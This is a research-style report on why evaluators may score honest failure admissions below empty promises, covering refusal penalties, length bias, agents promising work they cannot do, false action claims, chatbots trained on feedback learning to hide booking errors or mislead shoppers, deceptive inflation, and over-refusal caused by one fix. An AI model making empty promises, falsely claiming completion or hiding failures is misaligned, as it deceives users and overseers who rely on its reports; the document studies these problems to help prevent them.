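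The penalty also disappeared when participants rated the system as a whole. Average ratings of competence, trustworthiness and usefulness didn't differ significantly between the systems that refused and the one that never did. A developer who collects a rating for every answer would see a strong penalty for admissions, while one who asks for a single rating at the end of the session might see none. Reward models are usually trained on ratings of individual answers.

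Votes on Chatbot Arena suggest the same thing. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 comparisons in which users had sent one request and seen two answers. A classifier trained on hand-labelled examples identified the refusals and sorted them by reason. Ethical refusals are decisions not to help because of safety, law or propriety. Technical refusals cite a lack of ability or information, such as having no access to current prices. Only technical refusals resemble honest failure reports, and even then the model usually hasn't tried anything first.

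Ordinary answers won 36% of their comparisons, technical refusals 16% and ethical refusals 8%. The rest were losses or ties. Against an ordinary answer, technical refusals won 13% and ethical refusals 4%. Some of those refusals surely deserved to lose, since a model that says it lacks the information should lose to one that gives the right answer. But the votes don't show how often the winning answer was right and how often it was confidently made up.

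In a second study, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) gave the same pairs to GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. The two judges called far fewer ties than users did, which raised the win rates of all kinds of answer, so the adjusted figures in the last two rows of the table are a better guide. They estimate how much a refusal changes the chance of winning after accounting for the answer's length, its closeness in meaning to the request, and the same features of the rival answer.

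| | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers: win rate | 36% | 46% | 50% |
| Technical refusals: win rate | 16% | 27% | 24% |
| Ethical refusals: win rate | 8% | 31% | 27% |
| Technical refusals: adjusted change | −20 points | −20 points | −29 points |
| Ethical refusals: adjusted change | −32 points | −12 points | −23 points |

Both judges penalised ethical refusals less than users did. Pasch calls this moderation bias, and suggests that judges favour such refusals because their training rewarded caution about harmful requests. GPT-4o penalised technical refusals as much as users did, and Llama penalised them more. A developer therefore can't assume that a judge that penalises "I won't help with that" only lightly will do the same for "I couldn't do it".

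Nearly all the evidence on what users do after a refusal concerns policy refusals. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, compared cases in public chat logs where the same model refused one prompt and answered an almost identical one, mostly for risky requests, to estimate whether a refusal made the user less likely to write again. In 7 of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with precise enough estimates, a refusal lowered that likelihood by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

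In one of those six, refusals seemed to increase the number of users who wrote again, although the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Kireyev traces this to persistent users who kept retrying the refused request. Another message can therefore mean interest or annoyance, which is a problem for any evaluator that scores agents by user behaviour. An empty promise could also score well on this measure if the user writes again to ask for the promised spreadsheet.

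### Is length the cause?

In Pasch's data, the penalty for technical refusals barely changed after adjusting for length and other features. The gap between ordinary answers and technical refusals was 20 points for users both before and after the adjustment, and for GPT-4o it went from 19 points to 20. If length explained the penalty, the adjustment should have made it much smaller, so it is hard to argue that technical refusals lose mainly because they are short. These figures don't prove that length had no effect, because the adjustment covers several features at once. For instance, refusals are often compared with other refusals, which raises their raw win rate and could mask an effect of length.

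Longer answers generally won more often. An increase of one standard deviation in length went with a win rate 10.8 points higher with users as judges, 5.8 with GPT-4o and 13.5 with Llama. GPT-4o therefore gave length less weight than users did, but penalised technical refusals just as heavily.

Pasch's first study also used users' votes to examine length within each kind of refusal. For ethical refusals, one standard deviation more length was associated with a win rate 9 points higher. For technical refusals, the estimate was 2.6 points and not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that length makes no difference, because the margin of error of about 6 points either way allows an effect almost as large as the one for ethical refusals. Technical refusals had a small but clearer benefit from matching the request more closely in meaning, at 2.5 points per standard deviation.

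In Nahar and colleagues' study, two of the refusing groups saw a reason attached to each refusal, either "as I couldn't find sufficient relevant information" or "as I found conflicting information". Those five to seven extra words raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91 when participants saw two refusals among the 18 answers. With four refusals, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not a significant change. If participants simply preferred longer text, the gain should have been similar both times. It seems more likely that they gave the reason some credit at first and stopped once they had seen it too often.

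If length explains only a little, something else that usually comes with a short admission must explain the rest. The simplest explanation is missing information, since reply A gives no cause and no next step. This fits Hu and colleagues' finding that judges reward information more than length, and the benefit of giving a reason in Nahar and colleagues' experiment. But it is hard to square with hallucinations scoring far above refusals, since an invented answer adds no true information.

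People may also rate the report lower because they dislike the outcome. The user wanted a spreadsheet, and A is the reply that says there isn't one. S and B leave the user just as badly off, but the user doesn't find out until after rating them. A hallucination also delays the disappointment, because it seems to answer the question. Nahar and colleagues expected people with a strong need for definite answers to rate individual refusals especially low, but the gap between answers and refusals was much the same for everyone. That counts against one version of this explanation, though a general dislike of bad news remains plausible.

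For LLM judges, the best-supported possible explanation is that honest failure reports lack language claiming completion. In Advani's rewriting test, changing an admission into a claim of success reversed about a quarter of verdicts. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar effect in Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that simulates the output of an agent's tools. The model learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised the judge's scores without making the predictions more accurate. Completion language can only partly explain a preference for reply B, though, because the claim in B is that the work will be finished, not that it already is.

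The last candidate is tone. A is curt, while B thanks the user, sympathises and offers extras, which a judge might reward as cooperation. Zheng and colleagues, whose work Yang and colleagues cite, provide evidence against a strong effect. They submitted the same persuasive reply to every request in AlpacaEval 2.0. The reply contained no information about any task, and it won less than 1% of comparisons when GPT-4-1106-preview was the judge. Replies structured to attack the judge did better.

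That result rules out the simplest version of the worry, in which friendly text scores higher than real work. It is weaker evidence about how A and B would compare. The persuasive text was compared with answers that addressed the request, whereas neither A nor B contains a spreadsheet. B is also more specific than the persuasive text, which had to fit every request.

### A test that would separate the explanations

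The four invoice replies vary honesty and length in a two-by-two design, so a researcher could score all four with the same evaluator and compare how much the extra length raises the scores of the honest and dishonest replies. If the score rises more from A to D than from S to B, the evaluator rewards true, usable detail more than the same amount of empty planning.

The four replies wouldn't separate every explanation, because A and S differ in tone as well as in honesty. Three more replies would help. One is A padded to 160 words without any new facts, as suggested earlier. The second is a friendly admission of 20 words:

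> Thanks for sending these! Sorry, I couldn't open any of the 40 invoices, so I have not made the spreadsheet.

The third is a false success, also of 20 words:

> Thanks for sending these! I have worked through all 40 invoices, and the finished spreadsheet is now ready for you.

| Compare | To test for |
|---|---|
| A with padded A | Length |
| Padded A with D | Useful information |
| A with the friendly admission | Tone |
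| The friendly admission with S | Bad news against a promise |
| S with the false success | Language of completion |

The researcher would need to repeat this over many tasks, showing each pair in both orders, with and without the agent's record. If the penalty disappeared when the evaluator could see the record, it would have come from the evaluator's inability to check the reply, whereas a persistent penalty would suggest that the evaluator prefers the wrong qualities in a reply.

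Existing work covers parts of this test. Advani's rewrites changed the claim and kept the length about the same, but included no long versions. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) pairs short correct answers with long wrong ones, and long correct answers with short wrong ones, so a judge can't do well by always choosing the longer answer or always choosing the shorter one. However, its answers are solutions to problems, and none reports a failure.

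*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) comes closer to testing the effect of wording. It compares five kinds of response to the same queries, using scores from five reward models and GPT-4o. But it studies how to decline requests on policy grounds, and Pasch's judges treated ethical and technical refusals so differently that these scores can't stand in for scores of failure reports. No one seems to have run the full design yet, with honest and dishonest replies to a failed task at two lengths. It would need no new method and only a modest number of calls to a judge.

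### When length bias hurts honesty

A made-up scoring rule shows what length bias could do in such a test. Suppose an evaluator gives 1 point for honesty and 0.4 points for each doubling of length beyond 20 words:

score = h + 0.4 × log₂(words / 20)

Here h is 1 for an honest reply and 0 for a dishonest one. Going from 20 to 160 words doubles the length three times, so the long replies get a bonus of 1.2.

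| Reply | Honesty | Length | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| D (long, honest) | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| B (long, empty promise) | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| A (short, honest) | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| S (short, empty promise) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At equal length, this evaluator always scores the honest reply one point higher. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, D would beat B in about 73% of comparisons, and A would beat S equally often. But B scores 0.2 points higher than A and would beat it about 55% of the time, because B's length bonus adds more to its score than honesty adds to A's.

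Length bias by itself therefore doesn't favour dishonesty. It also favours long honest replies over short dishonest ones, and D comes first in the table. It harms honesty only when the honest report is short and the dishonest one is long. An agent with a detailed record of what it tried can write a long, true report, but an agent that can say only "the files wouldn't open" would have to pad its report to make it long.

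Under this rule, a dishonest reply outscores an honest one when it is more than 2^(1/0.4), or about 5.7, times as long. B is eight times as long as A, so it scores higher. Adding nine true words to A would reverse this, for example "They are password-locked PDFs. Please send me the password." This bias would at least push agents to add such details when they have them, which is good for the user up to a point.

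The numbers 1 and 0.4 are made up, and the values for real evaluators could be higher or lower. The newest judges seem to penalize padding, so their length term may be close to zero, or even negative for words that add nothing. The value of h is a greater concern, because an evaluator that can't tell whether a reply is honest gives no credit for honesty, which makes h 0 for all four replies. D and B then tie at 1.2, and B beats A in about 77% of comparisons.

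Advani's results suggest that h can be negative for a judge that accepts the agent's claims. If admitting failure lowered the score by half a point, A would score −0.5 and S would score 0. S would win even if A and S were the same length, and removing the length bias would not change that.

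## Why is a promise to do the work later hard to mark down?

An evaluator usually scores a promise before the work is due. It can check a claim that a spreadsheet is finished by looking for the file. But when the agent says, as in reply B, that the spreadsheet will be ready tomorrow morning, a missing file isn't yet evidence of a broken promise. By the time the user finds out whether the agent delivered, the score may already be in the training data.

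An evaluator could still reject B immediately if it knew that the agent can't run again until the user writes, but often it won't know. Tang and colleagues point out that developers give a model descriptions of its tools but almost never tell it whether it will run again. Someone who reads only the conversation doesn't know either. The failed attempts to open the invoices would be a warning sign, but they are in the agent's record, not its reply, so the evaluator sees only a friendly, detailed statement of willingness.

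Some users notice later that the promised work never arrived. In *ChatGPT promises to come back but never does*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, Andrew complains that GPT-4o kept saying it would return with completed coding work and never did. Another user describes realising this, sometimes weeks afterwards. A handful of posts can't show how common the problem is, but a rating given at the end of those conversations would not have reflected it.

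### When a promise is empty

Tang and colleagues treat a promise as a commitment in which the agent owes the user an action, once some condition holds, within some period. They consider only actions due after the agent's turn. A turn covers everything the agent does, including tool calls, before it hands control back to the user. Whether a commitment is empty depends on the agent's tools and whether it can act after the turn, schedule actions, remember things between conversations and assign work to people. An evaluator who knows these facts can therefore recognise an empty promise from a single turn.

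| Label | Example | What is wrong or right |
|---|---|---|
| Capability failure | "I'll email you the summary" | The agent has no email tool |
| Temporal failure | "I'll remind you tomorrow" | The agent won't be running tomorrow |
| Agentive failure | "A colleague will call you back" | The agent can't assign work to a colleague |
| Unanchored promise | "I'll remind you at 9 am" | The agent has a reminder tool but didn't call it |
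| False action claim | "Reminder set for 9 am" | No tool call set a reminder |
| Honest deferral | "I can't set reminders, but your phone can" | The agent can't do it and says so |

The three kinds of empty commitment are capability, temporal and agentive failures, and one promise can be more than one kind. Reply B is a temporal failure because the agent won't be running tomorrow morning, and a capability failure because it couldn't read the invoices even if it were.

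An unanchored promise is different because the agent could have kept it, but the user is just as badly off, since no reminder will arrive. A false action claim isn't a promise, and an evaluator can refute it immediately by checking the tool calls.

Tang and colleagues use "deferral" for a reply that declines an impossible request or tells the user how to get the result without the agent. Replies A and D are deferrals in that sense. Replies B and S, which this report calls deferring, are nearly the opposite, because they accept the request and put it off.

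### How often models make such promises

To measure this, Tang and colleagues wrote or collected 293 requests that invite a promise. Users ask for a reminder, an alert when something happens, a call from a member of staff, a message delivered later, or for the agent to remember something next time. The models answered each request in five setups:

- no tools
- basic tools such as a clock and a document search
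- basic tools and a scheduler
- basic tools and a memory that lasts between conversations
- basic tools and a way to pass work to human staff

In only half of the runs, the instructions accurately described what the agent could do after its turn. The agent was either a general assistant or a customer-support agent. Four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters produced 23,440 responses in total.

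With no tools and nothing stated, 45.9% of the general assistants' responses failed. Of all responses, 37.2% made an empty commitment and 8.7% made a false action claim. Another 41.2% were honest deferrals, so these models can decline such requests but do so inconsistently. Failure rates across the four models ranged from 35.5% for Qwen3.5 9B to 59.7% for Ministral 3 14B.

GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4% of responses in the same condition, and made no false action claims in its 5,860 responses across the study. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-6.1 Sol also labelled all the responses, including its own, and ran with a little reasoning, while the four smaller models ran with reasoning switched off. Still, a tenfold difference is hard to explain by these two factors alone, and it suggests that empty promises are mainly a problem of smaller models.

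The 45.9% also depends heavily on the mix of requests. Across the general assistant and the support agent, 82.0% of responses to requests to remember something failed, compared with 18.8% for requests to watch for an event. Over half of the requests came from templates, and these failed about twice as often as requests taken from recordings of voice-assistant commands (51.7% versus 26.2%).

In ordinary chat, users seldom asked for anything to happen later. Tang and colleagues searched 49,368 replies that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote in 2023 and 2024, when the chatbots in the sample had no tools. Their checker found 2.7 empty commitments per 1,000 replies. People who reviewed 49 of the detected promises confirmed only seven, which lowers the rate to about 0.4 per 1,000. Most of the others were part of a story or email the user had asked for. The rate may be higher now that people use assistants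 to monitor things and follow up, but the study has no recent logs.

The checker was more reliable on the benchmark. It has GPT-6.1 Sol pick out the promises, applies fixed rules to decide whether the setup could carry them out, and then has GPT-6.1 Sol answer five yes-or-no questions about the response. Two people labelled 300 responses. The checker caught 92% of the failures they found, but they agreed with only 69% of the failures it reported (its precision). If all the disputed cases were false alarms, and the checker had missed nothing, the failure rate would still be 31.5%. That is roughly 45.9% times the precision, so this estimate seems to depend on the checker being about as precise in the setup without tools as it is overall.

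Most of the false alarms were honest deferrals or clarifying questions that the checker had labelled as empty promises. Such errors are tolerable when estimating a rate, but they would be worse in a training penalty, which would punish some of the honest replies it was supposed to protect.

Giving the models a scheduler lowered the failure rate to 14.8%. The remaining failures included unanchored promises. Of the promises that the agent could keep only by calling a tool, 7.6% came without the call, excluding replies that mainly asked the user for a time or some other detail.

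Llama 3.1 8B failed in 50.2% of responses without tools, but it used the scheduler the most when it had one, backing 77.1% of requests with a call. Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3.5 9B declined more often without tools, but with a scheduler they also refused 9.3% and 15.0% of the requests they could have served. For these three models, making fewer empty promises seems to go with a general tendency to refuse rather than a better sense of what the agent can do.

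The four models failed in 30.6% of responses as customer-support agents without tools, less often than as general assistants. But 27.3% of the promises they made as support agents were that a colleague or team would act, compared with 1.3% as general assistants.

### Three fixes and what they cost

Tang and colleagues tried three fixes. The simplest adds a paragraph of facts to the model's instructions. For an agent without tools, the paragraph begins "You run only when the user sends a message." A stronger version, the capability card, adds an instruction to call the right tool now or say plainly that the model can't help. The last fix runs the checker on each finished reply and has the same model rewrite any reply that fails. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

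| Fix | Failures, no tools | Failures, with a scheduler | Over-refusals, with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Capability card | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Without tools, the agent can't do anything users ask for, so none of these fixes can cause over-refusals. Stating the facts also lowered failures from 32.8% to 19.5% with basic tools alone, and by six to eight percentage points in the memory and staff setups. It made almost no difference with a scheduler, because telling an agent that it can't act between messages without one doesn't make the agent use it.

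The capability card more than doubles the rate of over-refusals in the scheduler setup, from 6.9%. An operator who adopted it would see fewer reminders that never arrive, but more cases where the agent wrongly says it can't set one. A wrong refusal is better for the user, who can at least set an alarm, but the agent still hasn't done its job.

Rewriting has the best results, although it raised over-refusals by 5.0 points in the memory setup. It can't add a tool call, so at best it turns "I'll remind you at 9 am" into an admission that no reminder exists, even when the agent could have created one. Its results may also be inflated, because the same checker selects the replies to rewrite and scores the rewritten versions.

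### Would an evaluator reward an empty promise?

Tang and colleagues measured what models say but didn't ask anyone to score the promises, so their results don't show that an empty promise earns a higher reward than an admission, or that models learned to make them through reward. Models could have picked up the habit from human writing, in which people who promise to send something tomorrow usually can. The requests also differ, since the users in their study asked for something to happen later, whereas the user with 40 invoices wanted a spreadsheet now and B introduces the delay. The link from empty promises to reward is an inference, and its best support comes from two training experiments on related behaviour.

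Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama 3 8B on approval and disapproval from users simulated by the same model. In one set of tasks, the user wanted to book something such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad feedback when the chatbot mentioned the error, and over the course of training it learned to hide the error. Sometimes it claimed that the booking had gone through, and sometimes it questioned whether the trip was a good idea. It also carried on as if the failed call had never happened, for example by asking for more information.

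Carrying on in this way is the closest of these behaviours to reply B, because it keeps the user hopeful and makes no claim that anyone could check against the booking system. Williams and colleagues then used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot no longer learned to lie about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead. If that result generalises, a developer who penalises only false claims of success may get more evasion. However, the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues chose tasks with easily exploited feedback.

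The other experiment compared ratings before and after people knew the outcome. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained two versions of a shopping chatbot on ratings from a language model instead of people. One version learned from ratings given at the end of the conversation, and the other from ratings given after the model had seen a simulated outcome of the purchase. Then 200 people used the chatbots to choose products whose features they couldn't see. They rated the service right after deciding, and again once those who had bought something knew whether it met their requirements.

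| Chatbot learned from | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

People's first ratings on the five-point scale hardly differed between the chatbots, so a developer who collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the more truthful one. The false statements were about products, such as a television's resolution, rather than future work, but in both cases the evidence that separates a good reply from a bad one comes after the rater has scored the reply.

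### Scoring what the evaluator cannot see

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a theory of what happens when evaluators see only part of an agent's work. In their model, the evaluator averages the value of everything that might have happened in a run, weighting each possibility by how likely it seems. This average is the run's apparent value, which may differ from its true value. The evaluator then compares runs by the Bradley-Terry formula, using apparent values as the scores. With enough comparisons, ordinary training favours whatever has the highest apparent value.

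Some made-up numbers show how this works for the invoices. Suppose a spreadsheet delivered tomorrow is worth 1 to the user, an immediate admission of failure is worth 0, and a wasted day is worth −0.5. If the evaluator thinks there is a probability p that the agent will deliver, B's apparent value is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−0.5) = 1.5p − 0.5

B looks better than A whenever p is above one third. If p is 0.6, B's apparent value is 0.4 and it beats A in about 60% of comparisons. An evaluator who knew the agent couldn't deliver would set p to 0, and B would win only about 38% of comparisons.

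This calculation doesn't reward length directly, but length may still help B by making its promise more believable. An agent that has already planned the columns and the summary tab sounds more likely to deliver. S makes the same promise without those details, so it might get a lower p. A longer promise could therefore beat a shorter one even if the evaluator has no length bias in the strict sense.

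Lang and colleagues define overestimation error as the amount by which the apparent value exceeds the true value, or zero if it doesn't. Underestimation error is the amount by which the apparent value falls below the true value, or zero if it doesn't. B's true value is −0.5. When p is 0.6, its apparent value is 0.4, so its overestimation error is 0.9.

They use these errors to define two ways training can go wrong, both relative to an agent that does what is truly best for the user. An agent shows deceptive inflation if evaluators overestimate it more, on average, than they would the best agent, and its apparent value is also higher. If A and B were the only possible replies, A would be the better one, and an agent that always sent B would meet both conditions. If D were also possible and the evaluator valued its advice at 0.5, D would look better than B, so training would not favour B.

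Scott Emmons, one of the paper's authors, explained the idea to Filan in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* by recalling that, when told to clean the house as a child, he swept the dirt under the couch. The definition doesn't require the agent to intend anything or to understand what the evaluator believes. A model would qualify if it produced replies like B by chance, scored well and so produced more of them.

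The other failure is overjustification, in which the agent corrects an evaluator's low estimate of it in a way that leaves the user worse off. Emmons's example is a child who carries the broom through the living room while the parents are trying to watch television, to show them that cleaning is under way. In the paper's version, an agent installs a software package and can produce a long log that the user would rather not read. If the evaluator suspects that a short log means the agent skipped the installation, training can favour the long one.

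B's long plan looks like overjustification, but there is no good work behind it for the evaluator to underrate. The formal definition can still apply to B, because it requires only less underestimation on average and a lower true value than the best agent. Suppose the evaluator suspects that A comes from an agent that gave up without trying, and values A at −0.2 instead of 0. An agent that sends B instead of A removes this underestimation and leaves the user 0.5 worse off, so it meets both conditions even though it has no work to justify.

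Reply D is at greater risk of giving more justification than it needs. An evaluator that gives little weight to the agent's claim that it tried three ways of opening the files might give a higher score to a version with the full error log for all 40. Honest reports could then grow too long, even if the evaluator generally penalises length.

Lang and colleagues prove that if training on partial observations settles on behaviour that isn't the best for the user, and the best behaviour isn't among the options that the feedback rates highest, then the trained agent shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the evaluator.

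It also assumes that the evaluator's observations depend on the state of the world and not directly on the agent's actions. Lang and colleagues exclude cases like Reply B, and their example is an AI that manages someone's money and falsely tells them the money is growing. The definitions still make sense if we count a sent message as part of the state of the world, as the invoice example does, but this goes beyond the cases in their paper.

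Experience should correct the evaluator. If it knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly from that, the apparent and true values would agree on average. A user who had received B ten times would set p close to 0. A rater who sees many unrelated conversations, each for a few minutes, never gets that experience. Admitting failure may not improve an agent's reputation much either. Nahar and colleagues found that people rated a system's answers as no more accurate when it sometimes refused than when it never did.

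A developer could also try to correct for the evaluator's beliefs when interpreting the scores. Lang and colleagues did this in four toy cases, where they knew those beliefs exactly, and training found the best behaviour in three of them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) extends the theory to models of the evaluator that are only approximately right. For the invoice task it would be simpler to tell the evaluator that the agent won't be running tomorrow.

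### When putting the work off is right

A blanket penalty for postponing work would be a mistake, because sometimes the agent needs something from the user first. In reply D, for example, the agent needs the password, so its offer to start once the user sends it is not an empty promise.

Single-turn scoring may undervalue clarifying questions. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that annotators who see only the next reply prefer a complete answer that guesses what the user meant over a question that would settle it. They instead simulated the user's response to the question and the model's following answer, and judged the question by whether that answer was the one the user wanted. Models trained on these judgements did 4–5% better on factual questions, many of them ambiguous, when scored on how well their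 answers matched what different users had in mind. A direct answer won the comparison if it did equally well, so training did not reward needless questions.

Looking one message ahead would help with the invoice example too. After D, the user sends the password and the agent makes the spreadsheet. After B, the user asks the next morning whether the spreadsheet is ready, and the agent has nothing to send. An evaluator who stops at the first reply can overrate B and underrate D, because the value of each depends on what happens next.

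Postponing is also right when the agent has a scheduler and uses it, or when the work takes time. If an agent has started a two-hour job on a server and set a notification for when it ends, "I'll let you know when it finishes" is the correct reply, and reporting a failure would be wrong. The evaluator can't see the result yet, but it can check that the job and the notification exist. It should also check their details. Tang and colleagues looked only for a call to a suitable tool, so a reminder set for the wrong day would have passed.

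A scheduler would let the agent run tomorrow morning, but the invoices would still be locked, so the agent couldn't keep the promise in reply B. It could honestly promise only a reminder to send the password.

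## How does a small scoring gap change what a model learns?

In theory, a small scoring gap can change most of what a model says if the gap is consistent and training pushes hard towards higher scores. The experimental results are less clear-cut. Some experiments produced models that write longer answers or reassure a judge, and one produced models whose honesty about failure varied widely between training runs. No experiment seems to have traced a steady loss of honesty to length bias.

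### How training multiplies the gap

A model that is free to chase a score may drift into strange text that happens to score well. Developers often guard against this with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, so that training maximises

average score − β × drift

Drift here is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. It is zero if the probabilities are unchanged. β sets the size of the penalty for drift, so a low β gives the score more influence.

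The mix of replies that maximises this quantity has an exact formula:

new probability of a reply = old probability × e^(score/β) ÷ Z

Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. When there are only two replies, Z cancels out:

new odds of B over A = old odds × e^(gap/β)

Suppose an agent that can't open the invoices starts out sending A 80% of the time and B 20%, so the old odds of B to A are 0.25. Suppose also that B scores 0.2 higher than A, as it did under the made-up scoring rule earlier.

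| β | Odds multiplied by | B's share after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 27% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 93% |

If B scores 0.2 higher than A, it wins only about 55% of direct comparisons, but training on that gap with a β of 0.05 produces a model that almost always replies with B.

The model still sends A some of the time because of the drift penalty. At a β of 0.1, sending B every time would raise the average score by 0.16 but incur a penalty of 0.161, which is very slightly worse than not training at all. Sending B 65% of the time raises the score by 0.09, with a penalty of only 0.05.

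Only the ratio of the gap to β matters, so we can't tell whether a β of 0.1 is large or small without knowing the scale of the scores. In experiments from 2023, Singhal and colleagues normally used a β of 0.04 and treated 0.12 as a high penalty. Average scores in those experiments rose by about one point during training. B would be at 97% with a β of 0.04 and at 57% with a β of 0.12.

Some recent methods drop the penalty. Nothing in the objective then keeps the model producing A, and how common B becomes depends on how long training runs. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method, can also enlarge a small gap directly. In its original form, it divides scores by their spread among the answers to the same request. If those answers differ only in whether they are A or B, a gap of 0.02 has the same effect as a gap of 2.

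The formula describes where training would end if it worked perfectly. A real run stops earlier and learns from a limited sample of answers, so these percentages show what a gap could do and aren't forecasts.

### Choosing among several drafts

Best-of-N sampling produces a similar shift without training. If the scorer always ranks B above A, by however small a margin, a B is selected whenever at least one of the n drafts is a B. When each draft has a 20% chance of being a B, this happens with probability 1 − 0.8^n, which is 59% for four drafts and 83% for eight.

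Rejection sampling turns this choice into training data. With the 10 to 30 drafts per request that Lambert describes, B would make up between 89% and 99.9% of the answers kept. Smaller batches have a similar effect if the developer repeats the process. One round of best-of-four raises B's share from 20% to 59%, and if the model fully learns to reproduce that share, a second round raises it to 97%.

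The consistency of the gap matters more than its size. A judge with a 55% preference for B over A is 1.22 times as likely to pick each B as each A. If it picks at random with those odds, it chooses B at most 23% of the time, however many drafts it sees, which is barely more than the original 20%. A reward model trained on that judge's choices could learn the same 0.2-point gap but apply it every time, and so consistently rank B above A. Results with real drafts fall between these two cases, because two versions of A can differ by more than 0.2 points.

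### When the agent sometimes writes reply D

So far the agent has had only two replies to choose from. Suppose instead that it starts with A at 75%, B at 20% and the detailed honest reply, D, at 5%. Under the earlier scoring rule, D scores a full point more than B because the evaluator gives credit for honesty. If the evaluator can't recognise honesty, D and B tie, and both are 1.2 points ahead of A. With β at 0.1, the formula gives:

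| Reply | Before training | Evaluator recognises honesty | Evaluator cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| B | 20% | under 0.1% | 80% |
| D | 5% | over 99.9% | 20% |

The length bias that favoured B over A now favours D, so an honest reply becomes the most common. When the evaluator scores B and D equally, training removes A and leaves B and D in their original ratio of four to one. Most replies are then empty promises, only because the model produced them more often before training.

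The formula overestimates D's probability after training because it multiplies the probabilities even of answers that the model may never write during a real run. Training can reinforce only what the model writes. If D has a probability of 1 in 10,000, a run that draws 10,000 answers will contain about one example of it.

Even when D makes up 5% of responses, it can lose at first. In best-of-eight, with an evaluator that correctly ranks D highest, D wins only 34% of the time because the other 66% of batches don't contain it. B wins 56%. A second round would correct this by raising D to 96%, but a developer who stopped after one round would have made empty promises nearly three times as common.

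In this model, a preference for longer replies therefore harms honesty if the agent rarely writes detailed honest reports, or if the evaluator can't tell them from detailed false promises. Developers can partly control the first condition, since examples of good failure reports can make detailed honest reports more common before reinforcement learning begins.

### How much early training relied on length

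Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the reward gained in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) came from length. They trained Llama 7B models with three kinds of preference data: human ratings of answers to general questions (WebGPT), votes on technical answers from Stack Exchange, and machine-generated preferences about assistant dialogues (RLCD). Answers became longer with all three.

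The researchers then grouped the answers by length, in ranges of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), and compared scores within each group before and after training. If training had mainly taught the model to give better answers, a 150-token answer should have scored much higher afterwards.

| Preference data | Average length, in tokens | Share of the reward gain at equal length |
|---|---|---|
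| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% |
| Stack Exchange | 203 → 257 | 53% |

Longer answers accounted for nearly all the gain on WebGPT. Length mattered less on Stack Exchange, perhaps because its answers were already close to the maximum length the researchers allowed. The last column may understate real improvement, since some good additions, such as a worked example, make an answer longer.

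In a second experiment, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model, which had been trained on thousands of preferences, with a formula based only on length, which gave the most reward at a chosen target length. Simulated raters then compared each trained model's outputs with the starting model's, and the two methods had similar win rates. On WebGPT, the model trained on length won 56% of comparisons and the model trained on the learned reward won 58%. The figures were 64% and 63% on RLCD, and 59% and 58% on Stack Exchange.

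The simulated raters' own length bias, if they had one, can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens, compared with 118 for the length-trained model, but won only 48% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the drift penalty made the difference, because repetitive filler would have taken the model far from its starting point and it had to gain length by writing more descriptive text. Without the penalty, the length-trained model won only 53% of comparisons on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

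If that is right, rewarding length can produce plausible detail instead of the kind of padding that newer judges penalise. An agent with nothing true to add might get that detail by describing the columns of a spreadsheet it will never make.

The length bias began as a slight imbalance in the data and first grew during reward model training, before any reinforcement learning. WebGPT's raters preferred the longer answer in 55.7% of pairs, close to the 55% in the example above. Yet among eight answers to the same question, the reward model's scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with length. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models learned little from most pairs and made confident predictions on only a few, mostly those where raters had preferred the longer answer. When a reward model was confident and wrong, it had usually chosen the longer answer.

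On WebGPT, tripling the drift penalty cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 120 and removed almost half of the reward gain, much as expected from the formula. On RLCD, answers stayed about the same length.

These are small models from 2023, trained against reward models that developers have since improved and in some cases overcorrected. The formula amplifies a bias in either direction, so a reward model that penalizes long answers could train a model to leave out the useful detail in D.

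### Penalising admissions without length bias

An outcome reward can't favour length or a friendly tone, but it can still discourage honest failure reports, because these reports occur only in failed attempts.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and solves it in three. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average reward is 0.375. Training makes everything in the three successful attempts more probable and everything in the five failed ones less probable, including any sentence that admits the failure. Training penalizes a false "solved" in a failed attempt just as much, but it also rewards that word in successful attempts, whereas an honest admission of failure appears only in failed ones. If all eight attempts fail, they all score exactly the average, and the model learns nothing from the group.

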